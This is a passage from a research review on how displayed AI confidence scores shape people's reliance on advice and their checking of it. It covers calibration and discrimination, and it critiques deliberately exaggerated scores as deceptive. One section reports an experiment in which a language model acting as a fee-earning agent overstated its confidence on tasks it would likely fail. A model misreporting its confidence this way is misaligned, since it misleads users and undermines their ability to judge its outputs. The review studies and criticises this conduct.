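The "highly confident" label led students to accept more advice, which helped on the 45 missions where the advice was right and hurt on the 5 where it was wrong. The other label led them to reject slightly more advice, both right and wrong. Overall, the labels produced a net gain of less than one mission in 100.

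Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions, separates a person's general readiness to agree from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. It measures the ability as

$$d' = z(\text{share of right advice accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong advice accepted})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts both kinds equally often has a $d'$ of zero. The students' $d'$ was 1.87 on somewhat-confident missions and 1.80 on highly confident ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels changed how ready they were to agree, but did not help them recognise errors.

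In practice missions without the Recommender, the students chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. If they had used the labels to accept all the highly confident advice and worked out the other missions themselves, they would have been right on about 86 or 87 missions in 100 while working on only half of them. Their actual accuracy was close to that, but they did not save the effort. They still spent around ten seconds on a typical highly confident mission, and they rejected most of the wrong advice there. They had no other task, so they had little reason to work less hard. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people with a second task might depend more on such labels.

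The same experiment tested transparency, which here means showing how the Recommender produced its advice. For half the missions, students saw only how much weight it gave to travel time, fuel and visibility. For the other half, bar graphs also showed each vehicle's score and the conditions included in the calculation. If the Recommender had left out rain, for instance, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and a student could see the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

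The extra detail reduced underreliance. Acceptance of right advice rose from 86% to 91%, and $d'$ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. Overreliance barely changed, as students rejected wrong advice 73% of the time with the detail and 72% without it. With the detail, they also decided about a second faster, reported less workload, and rated the system as slightly more trustworthy and easier to use.

Tatasciore and colleagues had expected students to use the two kinds of information together, turning to the graphs when a low-confidence label indicated that an error was most likely. Confidence scores in general are shown with a similar hope. If students had used the graphs this way, the graphs would have helped most on somewhat-confident missions, but the researchers found no sign of that in students' accuracy.

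The wording of the labels is probably not the cause. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two earlier studies by Bartlett and McCarley, in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An automated aid expressed its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used the aid.

Showing confidence as a percentage did no better in a simulation of ship navigation. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 56 psychology students steer a ship to avoid collisions, with advice from an aid called Caskade. The advice was right on 24 of the 32 occasions when the ship had to turn. Half the students saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, which ranged from 65% to 80%. They followed 75% of its advice to turn, compared with 72% for the students who did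 not see it. When the advice was wrong, they followed it 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the other group. Neither difference was significant, and the display did not significantly affect how safely the students steered or how much they trusted the aid.

With so few students, a moderate effect could have gone undetected, particularly on the eight occasions when the advice was wrong. But there are also good reasons why the display might have been useless. The students seem to have noticed for themselves where the advice was less reliable, since across both groups they followed 81% of it on easy problems and 64% on difficult ones. Caskade made more errors when a left turn and a right turn were almost equally safe, and the students could see the ships' paths and received a score after every decision. The displayed confidence also understated the difference in reliability. On the easiest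 problems Caskade was always right but displayed 75–80%, while on the hardest it was right less than 60% of the time and displayed 65–69%.

### Experiments that found gains

The clearest gain comes from *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), in which 272 Americans guessed whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants saw a table of facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation. The AI's predictions were right 80% of the time. After ten practice cases, participants judged 40 more for a bonus of up to $4, and learned after each one whether they were correct. Their average accuracy depended on what they were shown.

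| Information from the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and its confidence in that case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Behzad and colleagues tested these results against a separately recruited group with no AI. A comparison with people who saw only the prediction better isolates what the score adds. That difference is 3.5 points, about twice its likely standard error, so it is borderline significant.

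A rough calculation from the paper's statistical models suggests that, for a typical participant, showing confidence raised acceptance of right predictions from about 93% to 96% but lowered acceptance of wrong ones only from about 74% to 72%. Most of the benefit therefore came from less underreliance, as it did with transparency in the vehicle task. Acceptance of wrong predictions changed little overall because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Participants became more suspicious of wrong predictions with low confidence, but more accepting of wrong predictions with high confidence, a danger discussed in the next section. By contrast, telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time made them more likely to agree with it by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong.

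Whether a score helps may depend on how good the AI is. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), asked 135 people to identify objects in 192 images blurred by visual noise. They chose from 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. Each person worked with one of three AI classifiers, one worse than people at the task, one about as good, and one better. Some participants saw a single highlighted category as advice, while the others saw shades of green showing the probability the classifier assigned to each of the 16.

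The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and had no significant effect with the middle one. Someone who would be right 80% of the time without the shading would be right about 82% of the time with it when using the best classifier, and about 75% when using the worst. The shading also made people less likely to change their answers with the best classifier and more likely to change them with the other two.

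Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's scores misled people because those scores were also the most poorly calibrated, but their experiment could not separate the effect of accuracy from that of calibration. The shading also showed the classifier's second and third choices, so a person could benefit from seeing "boat" as an alternative to "car" without using the confidence at all. Each group had only 20 to 24 people. The regression the researchers describe adjusts for the amount of noise but not for each person having given 192 answers, which makes small differences between groups look more certain than they are.

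The third positive result is the hardest to interpret. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six additions to AI advice, with 18 people testing each. Participants chose which of two meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with the AI's recommendation, and finally with an addition such as a written explanation or a confidence score. The researchers report that confidence scores significantly improved accuracy and "engagement".

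Engagement here appears to mean how often people changed their answers, rather than how much they checked the advice. The reported figure fell from 0.183 after the bare recommendation to 0.033 after the confidence score. The gain in accuracy can't be credited to the AI's confidence alone, because the score was always shown in the last stage, when people had also had longer to think. The display also included an estimate of the user's own chance of being right, which a language model produced from a prompt that contained the correct answer. That estimate may have given away information that no real system would have.

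### Why the results differ

Among these experiments, the AI's accuracy compared with that of people working alone goes some way towards explaining the split.

| Experiment | AI compared with people alone | Payment for accuracy | Effect of confidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Worse (75% and 83%) | Up to A$30 | None |
| Pharmer and colleagues | About equal | None | None |
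| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, worst AI | Worse | None | Lower |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, middle AI | About equal | None | None |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, best AI | Better | None | Higher |
| Behzad and colleagues | Slightly better (80% and 78%) | Up to $4 | Higher |
| Chen, Luo and Sra | Better (78% and 65%) | $1 | Higher |

Confidence scores helped only in experiments where the AI was better than the people using it. This makes sense if scores mainly reassure people about good advice. A high score discourages people from rejecting correct advice, which is more useful when the AI is better than they are, because that is when they lose most by rejecting it. The experiments are few and differ in many other ways, so this is only a pattern worth testing. Payment explains the results less well, since scores brought no benefit where the rewards were largest.

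A score also adds little if people can already tell which cases are hard and the AI fails on the same ones, as seems to have happened with the ships. It adds more if people and the AI make different errors. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had earlier found that 132 people combined their own judgement with an AI's almost as well as possible. Even those with the worst classifier did better with it than without it. The researchers credit people's familiarity with everyday objects, the requirement to rate their own confidence, and the feedback after every image. All the participants saw the AI's confidence whenever they had its help, so we can't tell from this result how much the display contributed.

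Feedback may also make a confidence score less important. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an AI's answer, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. In the question-answering experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict when people switched their answers. Participants in the vehicle, ship, income and image experiments all learned how they had done after each case, but feedback is rarely so prompt in ordinary use. Scores might therefore have more influence, for better or worse, on people who never find out which answers were wrong.

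It also matters how often low-confidence advice is right. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid to deal with in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Some who saw the current confidence rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule because such advice was right only 25% of the time. In the vehicle task, low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so the same rule would have led students to the wrong vehicle more often than the right one. To do better, they had to work out which recommendations were wrong.

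Most of these tasks gave people little extra information to check the advice against. The facts about a person's income, the ships' paths and the noisy image were all on the screen from the start, so a low score could only prompt people to look at the same information again. None of the experiments recorded searches or opened sources, and the closest measure of where people directed their effort was decision time in the vehicle task. By contrast, a doctor who sees a low score can order another test, and a chatbot user can look for a better source. Scores might be more useful in such cases, but only if people respond by seeking the extra information instead of just trusting the advice less.

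## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong?

Confidence scores may be poorly calibrated, so that answers scored at 90%, for example, are right only 70% of the time. They may also discriminate poorly, so that wrong answers get much the same scores as right ones. These faults affect checking differently, and correcting one doesn't correct the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if, for every value $c$ that it takes,

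$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{score} = c) = c$$

To measure how far an AI departs from this, researchers usually sort its $n$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ with similar scores. They then take the average gap between each group's accuracy and its mean score, weighted by the size of the group. The result is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{mean score}(B_m)\bigr|$$

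The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means they do so no better than chance.

An AI that is right 70% of the time and displays 70% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5. An AI that displays 52% on every right answer and 51% on every wrong one has an AUC of 1 but is very poorly calibrated. Its users could still catch every error if they knew that 51% meant the answer was wrong.

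*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports a similar result for 554 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model's confidence scores averaged 97%, but only 53% of its answers were right. The researchers eliminated the overall overconfidence by rescaling the scores so that their average matched the model's accuracy. The AUC barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.62, because rescaling adds no information about which answers are wrong.

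In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) calibrated GPT-5-mini's confidence and used it to choose between the model's answer and a human's. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because the model's confidence was similar on its right and wrong answers, and partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

### How bad scores misdirect checks

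Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 800 with a confidence score of 97% and 200 with a score of 65%. If both scores are accurate, 24 of the high-scoring answers and 70 of the low-scoring ones are wrong. A person has time to check 240 answers, and each check finds any error present. The table compares this case with one in which the scores are unrelated to accuracy and 9.4% of the answers in each group are wrong.

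| How the person checks | Errors found, scores accurate | Errors found, scores meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| 240 answers at random | 23 | 23 |
| 80 high-scoring and 160 low-scoring answers | 58 | 23 |

Accurate scores let the person find more than twice as many errors with the same amount of work. However, the 80 checks on high-scoring answers catch only 2.4 of the 24 errors there, so the person still misses nine in ten of them.

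When the scores are meaningless, directed checks are no better than random ones overall, and they leave more errors in the high-scoring group. That group now contains 75 errors, of which directed checks find about 8 and random checks would find 18.

A simple audit that compares the average score with the AI's overall accuracy could miss this problem, because both are 90.6% whether the scores are accurate or meaningless. The expected calibration error reveals it by comparing scores with accuracy within each group. The error is zero when the scores are accurate and about 10 percentage points when they are meaningless.

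Checking some high-scoring answers is the only way to discover that they are less reliable than they look. But if the scores are accurate, checking all 200 low-scoring answers and 40 of the others would find more errors, 71 instead of 58.

Poor calibration is less harmful here if discrimination stays good. Suppose the AI displayed 99% and 83% for the same two groups, instead of 97% and 65%. The lower score would still mark the worse group, and the same directed checks would find the same 58 errors. But a person who sees 83% instead of 65% may decide not to check.

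### Experiments with misleading scores

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26%. A label described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

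The researchers call advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with calibrated advice and by only 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated advice.

The experiment compares puzzles where the label pointed people in the right direction with puzzles where it misled them. That is closer to a test of discrimination than of calibration in the usual sense. Calibration describes a set of answers and can't apply to a single one, since even a perfectly calibrated AI is sometimes wrong at 90% confidence.

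The confidence labels affected both overreliance and underreliance. Fregosi and colleagues measure overreliance among people who began with a right answer and received wrong advice. Their odds ratio divides how often these people switched to the wrong advice by how often they kept their own answer. It was 0.46 when the advice was labeled high-confidence and 0.14 when it was labeled low-confidence. The underreliance ratio covers people who began with a wrong answer and received right advice, and divides how often they rejected the advice by how often they accepted it. It was 0.53 at high confidence and about 6 at low confidence.

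Underconfidence on right advice therefore seems to have had a larger effect than overconfidence on wrong advice. Most people who had the right answer kept it even when the AI gave wrong advice with high confidence, but people who needed the AI's help usually rejected it when the AI seemed unsure. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each confidence label was shown with different puzzles. The moderate label even produced less overreliance than the low one, which is hard to explain by confidence alone.

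Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, changed the general level of the confidence scores instead. They asked 126 people to identify which of three American cities appeared in a photo. People working alone were right 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photos and then judged 30 more, without finding out whether they or the AI were right.

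In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants before the practice photos whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also gave feedback on the practice photos.

| AI's average score | Advice adopted, not told | Gain in accuracy, not told | Advice adopted, told | Gain in accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
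| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, displaying confidence ten points too high or too low removed about 40–45% of the benefit of advice. Only about a quarter of the people affected recognised that the AI was overconfident or underconfident.

The overconfident scores may also have been less useful for telling right advice from wrong. Li and colleagues report a "misuse rate" of 41% for the overconfident AI and 28% for the calibrated one. These rates are consistent with the other reported figures only if they mean the share of adopted advice that was wrong. On that reading, people adopted about the same amount of right advice from both AIs, but nearly 80% more wrong advice from the overconfident one. If every score had simply been raised equally, people would normally have accepted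 more right advice too.

Telling people about the miscalibration made about three quarters of them aware of it but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. The underconfident AI was better than its scores implied, but people told about the miscalibration did not use it significantly more. Both groups also trusted the AI's answers less than people who received no warning did, although the answers were just as accurate.

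The wording of the warning may partly explain this result. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. People knew whether to adjust the scores up or down, but had only ten practice photos to work out how much.

More feedback can solve this problem. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only its confidence scores. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned whether it was right after each of 50 answers. For some groups, they made the scores too high or too low without changing how well the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants with the overconfident AI judged 55% of the first ten answers correctly and 87% of the last ten, compared with 86% of the last ten for people who saw unaltered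 scores.

Participants struggled only when the researchers reversed the scores, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. In that group, 44% failed to learn the pattern. People can therefore correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, at least under unusually good conditions like these, where the ideal cut-off would have classified 97% of answers correctly and feedback was immediate. With an AUC near GPT-4.1's 0.64, the pattern would be much harder to notice.

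### When a less accurate AI is a better adviser

Good discrimination can help more than higher accuracy. Suppose a person who is right 57% of the time alone gets advice from an AI that is right 55% of the time, with confidence scores that always show which answers are wrong. The person can accept the right answers and work out the other 45% alone, which gives 55% + 0.57 × 45%, or about 81%. If the AI is instead right 66% of the time but its scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, the same person does best by accepting every answer, which gives 66%.

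Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, generalise this to scores with imperfect discrimination. An ideal user works out how likely the AI is to be right, given its score, and accepts the advice if this exceeds their own chance of being right, $h$. If the AI's overall accuracy is $\theta$, the user's final accuracy is

$$h\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r)+(1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr]+\theta\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr]$$

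$$r=\frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $d$ is the distance between the average scores of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations on the logit scale, and it corresponds to an AUC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. The part of the formula multiplied by $h$ covers low-scoring answers, where people use their own judgement. The rest covers right answers that score high enough to be accepted.

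They tested the idea on 110 people, who watched 100 short animations and judged which of four colours had the most dots. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and score, and could then revise. Participants learned the correct answer each time. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

| AI's accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
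|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People with the 55% AI did significantly better than people with any of the first three AIs, all of which were right more often. They also came close to what the formula predicts for an ideal user, although they had feedback after every answer to help them.

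Designers may rarely face this trade-off. Across 102 versions of language models on a reading test, Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC, so the more accurate model usually has the higher AUC too. An AUC of 0.99 is also far above what GPT-4.1 achieved in the earlier example.

The formula also assumes that a person's own accuracy doesn't vary with the AI's score. Suppose a person is right 50% of the time when the AI's score is 60%, and 90% of the time when it is 80%. Even if both scores are accurate, this person should accept the 60% advice and reject the 80% advice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that people are unlikely to discover rules like this. They propose building scores that account for the user's own confidence, so that a higher score always deserves at least as much trust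 as a lower one.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

Some researchers have argued that accurate confidence scores are not always the best ones to show. People often give too little weight to good advice, and a higher score might lead them to give it the right amount. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried to find the most useful way to exaggerate the AI's confidence.

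They collected thousands of responses to advice and found that people changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time. They trained two small neural networks to predict when people would respond and by how much, then searched for the distortion that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. For an answer with a true confidence of $p$, the display shows $q$, where

$$\operatorname{logit}(q)=\alpha\,\operatorname{logit}(p)+\beta$$

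With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$, for example, 65% becomes 83% and 97% becomes 99%. This damages calibration but doesn't affect discrimination, because the AI's answers and the order of the scores stay the same.

The researchers tested the distortion on four tasks, each a set of 32 questions with two possible answers, such as which period a painting came from. They recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly gave them true or exaggerated scores. On nearly all the tasks, accuracy rose more with exaggerated scores. Among British participants, who did two of the tasks, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for city photos.

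The gains were largest where the AI was much better than people. On paintings, the AI was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in about 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that made people accept its advice more often would help. On detecting sarcasm, the AI was right 78% of the time and people 73%, so under the same assumption it would be right in only about 57% of disagreements.

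This probably explains some of the conflict with Li and colleagues, whose AI was only five points better than people at recognising cities, while Vodrahalli and colleagues' AI was about 17 points better at a similar task. A higher confidence score doesn't always increase acceptance. In the lie-detection experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people departed further from the AI's verdicts when its confidence was higher.

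*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives a different justification for a similar distortion. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people treat 90% as 80%, a system could display 90% when its estimate is 80%.

Participants in their experiments saw an AI's prediction, then decided whether to cancel outdoor plans or approve loans. Calibrating the scores hardly changed how closely decisions followed the predictions, but adding the psychological correction significantly increased this agreement, which doesn't measure whether the decisions were accurate.

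Understated confidence can be useful too. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to recognise potentially cancerous white blood cells with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Some saw confidence scores that understated its accuracy, some saw well-calibrated scores, and others saw only its answers. In a later test without the AI, only the people who had seen the understated scores had become better calibrated. Accuracy improved by about the same amount in all three groups.

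*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moves towards the AI's displayed confidence without any change in their accuracy. Exaggerated scores could therefore make people too sure of themselves as well as of the AI, which would give them less reason to look for errors.

### What overstatement does to checking

None of these experiments on deliberately overstated confidence recorded whether people checked the advice, and participants had little to check it against. Encouraging people to accept advice is most useful in that situation, because their own guess would be worse. When people can look up the answer, the same encouragement may stop them from doing so.

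In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, suppose each answer has £1 at stake and each check costs 20p. If the AI displays the accurate 97% and 65%, the person checks the 200 low-scoring answers, because each check gains 35p on average, more than it costs. They find 70 errors and end up with 976 right answers. If the AI displays 99% and 83%, a check on a low-scoring answer seems to gain only 17p, less than it costs, so the person checks nothing and gets 906 right. This saves £40 of checking but loses £70 to the extra errors.

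Some indirect evidence suggests that people would respond this way. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low displayed confidence reduced agreement with the AI and lengthened diagnosis times. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people using one of their uncertainty displays searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Raising the lowest scores would weaken the signal that prompts this extra work.

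### Is it deceptive?

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead users, and they don't recommend the method for practical use. There is a strong case against it, because showing users 83% when the true figure is 65% misinforms them in order to change what they do, and the benefit depends on their believing the false figure.

The best argument for deliberately distorting the displayed confidence is that people misread probabilities, so a distorted number may leave them with a more accurate impression. But a number adjusted for how the average person misreads it will mislead anyone who reads it correctly, including a doctor who uses it in a calculation. Showing less detail is a more honest alternative, discussed in the section on coarse signals.

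The benefit of overstated confidence may not last, either. In *Learning to Trust*, people who received feedback learned to discount inflated scores within 50 answers. Overstatement also makes wrong answers look more certain, and *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that confident wrong answers damage trust more than hesitant right ones. People who discover the exaggeration may therefore reject good advice.

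Users also can't easily tell whether an exaggeration is for their benefit. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, even if it fails. They prove that always reporting confidence honestly is not an equilibrium in their two-period model. If users expected honesty, they would treat a failure after a confident report as bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

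They then put a language model in the agent's position and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, this removed 68% of the benefit users could have gained from delegating. Users who understood the agent's incentives could recover less than a third of that loss. Unlike the distortion Vodrahalli and colleagues tested, this exaggeration gives likely failures the same score as likely successes, so users can't undo it by lowering every number.

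## How should a language model show where it is unsure?

A single confidence score can describe a lie detector's verdict on a statement, but a chatbot's answer may contain dozens of claims, some certain and others little better than guesses. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Displaying 60% makes the whole answer look doubtful, although on average 9.5 of its claims are right. There is also a 40% chance that at least one claim is wrong, which a display of 95% would obscure. Both numbers are accurate, but neither helps a reader who has time to check only one claim decide which to check.

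People interpret confidence percentages in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is.

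Scoring each claim separately would show people which ones to check, but only if each score is informative about its own claim. There are three common ways to get such a score.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Designers can use these probabilities as a ready-made measure of uncertainty. For a word made of $k$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, Villavicencio and colleagues calculated

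$$\text{uncertainty} = 1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i\right)$$

If a word's three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, its uncertainty is 29%.

Highlighting a model's low-probability words can mislead readers, because the model may be unsure of the wording but not of the fact. If it could equally well write "starts", "begins" or "opens", each word gets a low probability even though all three sentences would be true. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested highlighting with 30 programmers who were using AI code suggestions. They worked faster and made better-targeted edits when the highlights marked tokens that a separate model expected programmers to change, but not when they marked the tokens with the lowest probability.

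A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model must give a whole number from 0 (almost no chance of being right) to 100 (total certainty). This works for a whole answer or for each step in an argument. But as the paper's title suggests, the number may mainly reflect how firmly the model holds to its answer. It also tends to be too high. GPT-4.1's stated confidence averaged 97% when about half its answers were right.

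Researchers can also ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. The answers vary because the model picks its tokens partly at random. If eight of ten answers to the biodiversity question named Colombia, Colombia would score 80%. For longer answers, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes splitting an answer into separate assertions and comparing each with the full text of the other answers.

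Measuring agreement takes more computing, about ten times as much for ten answers as for one, and it misses an important kind of error, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. If the model names Venezuela ten times out of ten, Venezuela scores 100% even if it is wrong. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring short stretches of text, notes that uncertainty measured by agreement is lowest on these confident, repeated errors. All three methods measure the model's behaviour without consulting any source, so even a very detailed display of their scores is no substitute for checking the facts.

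### Whole answer, reasoning step or word

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether the placement of the scores matters. Their 192 participants were Americans who had used language models before, most of them graduates and none in a medical job. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from answers that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of those answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search Google in a panel on the same page, and the researchers logged both.

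Each of the four groups had 48 people, assigned at random. One group saw no scores. Another saw a partly red bar showing the uncertainty the model had stated for the whole answer. The step-level group saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The word-level group saw words shaded in red according to their token probabilities, and could move a slider to hide the fainter shading.

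| | No scores | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7% | No significant change |
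| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points on both right and wrong answers, so underreliance fell and overreliance rose. Accuracy hardly changed because half the answers were wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same rates of agreement would have raised accuracy from about 79% to 84%.

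Oddly, marking words as doubtful made people more willing to accept the answer, perhaps because the shading made everything else look safe. *SpanUQ* warns that users may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others found them distracting.

Scores on reasoning steps had a different effect. People opened a link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. But they agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw no scores. They also said they had based their answer on the AI's on 74.3% of questions, up from 67.5%.

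Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a form of internal verification. After reading scored arguments on both sides, people may well feel that they have checked the answer. One participant said there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information. But the same model wrote the answer, the arguments and the scores, so it could repeat a mistake in all three. A detailed display can therefore lead people to skip outside checking without giving them any independent evidence.

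It is less clear that the lost checks mattered. People in the step-level group searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. The first figure is close to the overall rate among people who saw no scores, so the display may mainly have removed searches on right answers, as a good display should. But link clicks also fell, and accuracy did not improve. Checking also seems to have helped little on these questions. One participant who reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident got half of the questions wrong. Losing searches on wrong answers would do more harm if a search would usually settle the question.

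The experiment can't show that placement alone caused these differences, because the scoring method and the design changed with it. The word scores came from token probabilities and the other scores from the model's own statements, which the researchers adjusted further for the step-level display. A bar, a diagram and red shading also look very different. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. That makes the displays realistic, but the diagram might have reduced checking even with no scores on it. They also compared three displays on about ten measures, and the main differences were significant only at the 5% level, so one of them could easily be due to chance.

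The participants were not medical experts, who might have spotted errors without searching or known better where to look. They saw fixed answers, so they could not ask the chatbot follow-up questions, as people often do when in doubt. The researchers also deliberately used scores as current methods produce them, without selecting for quality. Scores that better separated right claims from wrong ones might have helped.

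Earlier research suggests that highlighting can help. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people chose products using a language model that sometimes gave them wrong information. Simple colour-coded highlighting made them substantially more likely to spot the errors and improved their decisions, while most other measures stayed the same. A coloured mark can point directly to a wrong product detail because the detail is a single fact. The medical questions required people to judge a whole argument, and a red word in the middle of it may not have shown what was in doubt.

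Highlighting may also work no better than a general warning. In a numerical estimation task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), fewer people adopted the AI's estimate outright when they saw uncertainty highlighting, but a plain disclaimer had a similar effect. The results differed on the paper's other task, a set of law-school admission questions.

### Putting doubt into words

A chatbot can also express doubt in the sentence itself. Villavicencio and colleagues modelled their experiment on one by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *I'm Not Sure, But…*, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they wanted. Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had written in 2023, half of which were wrong.

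The researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers they showed two groups, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
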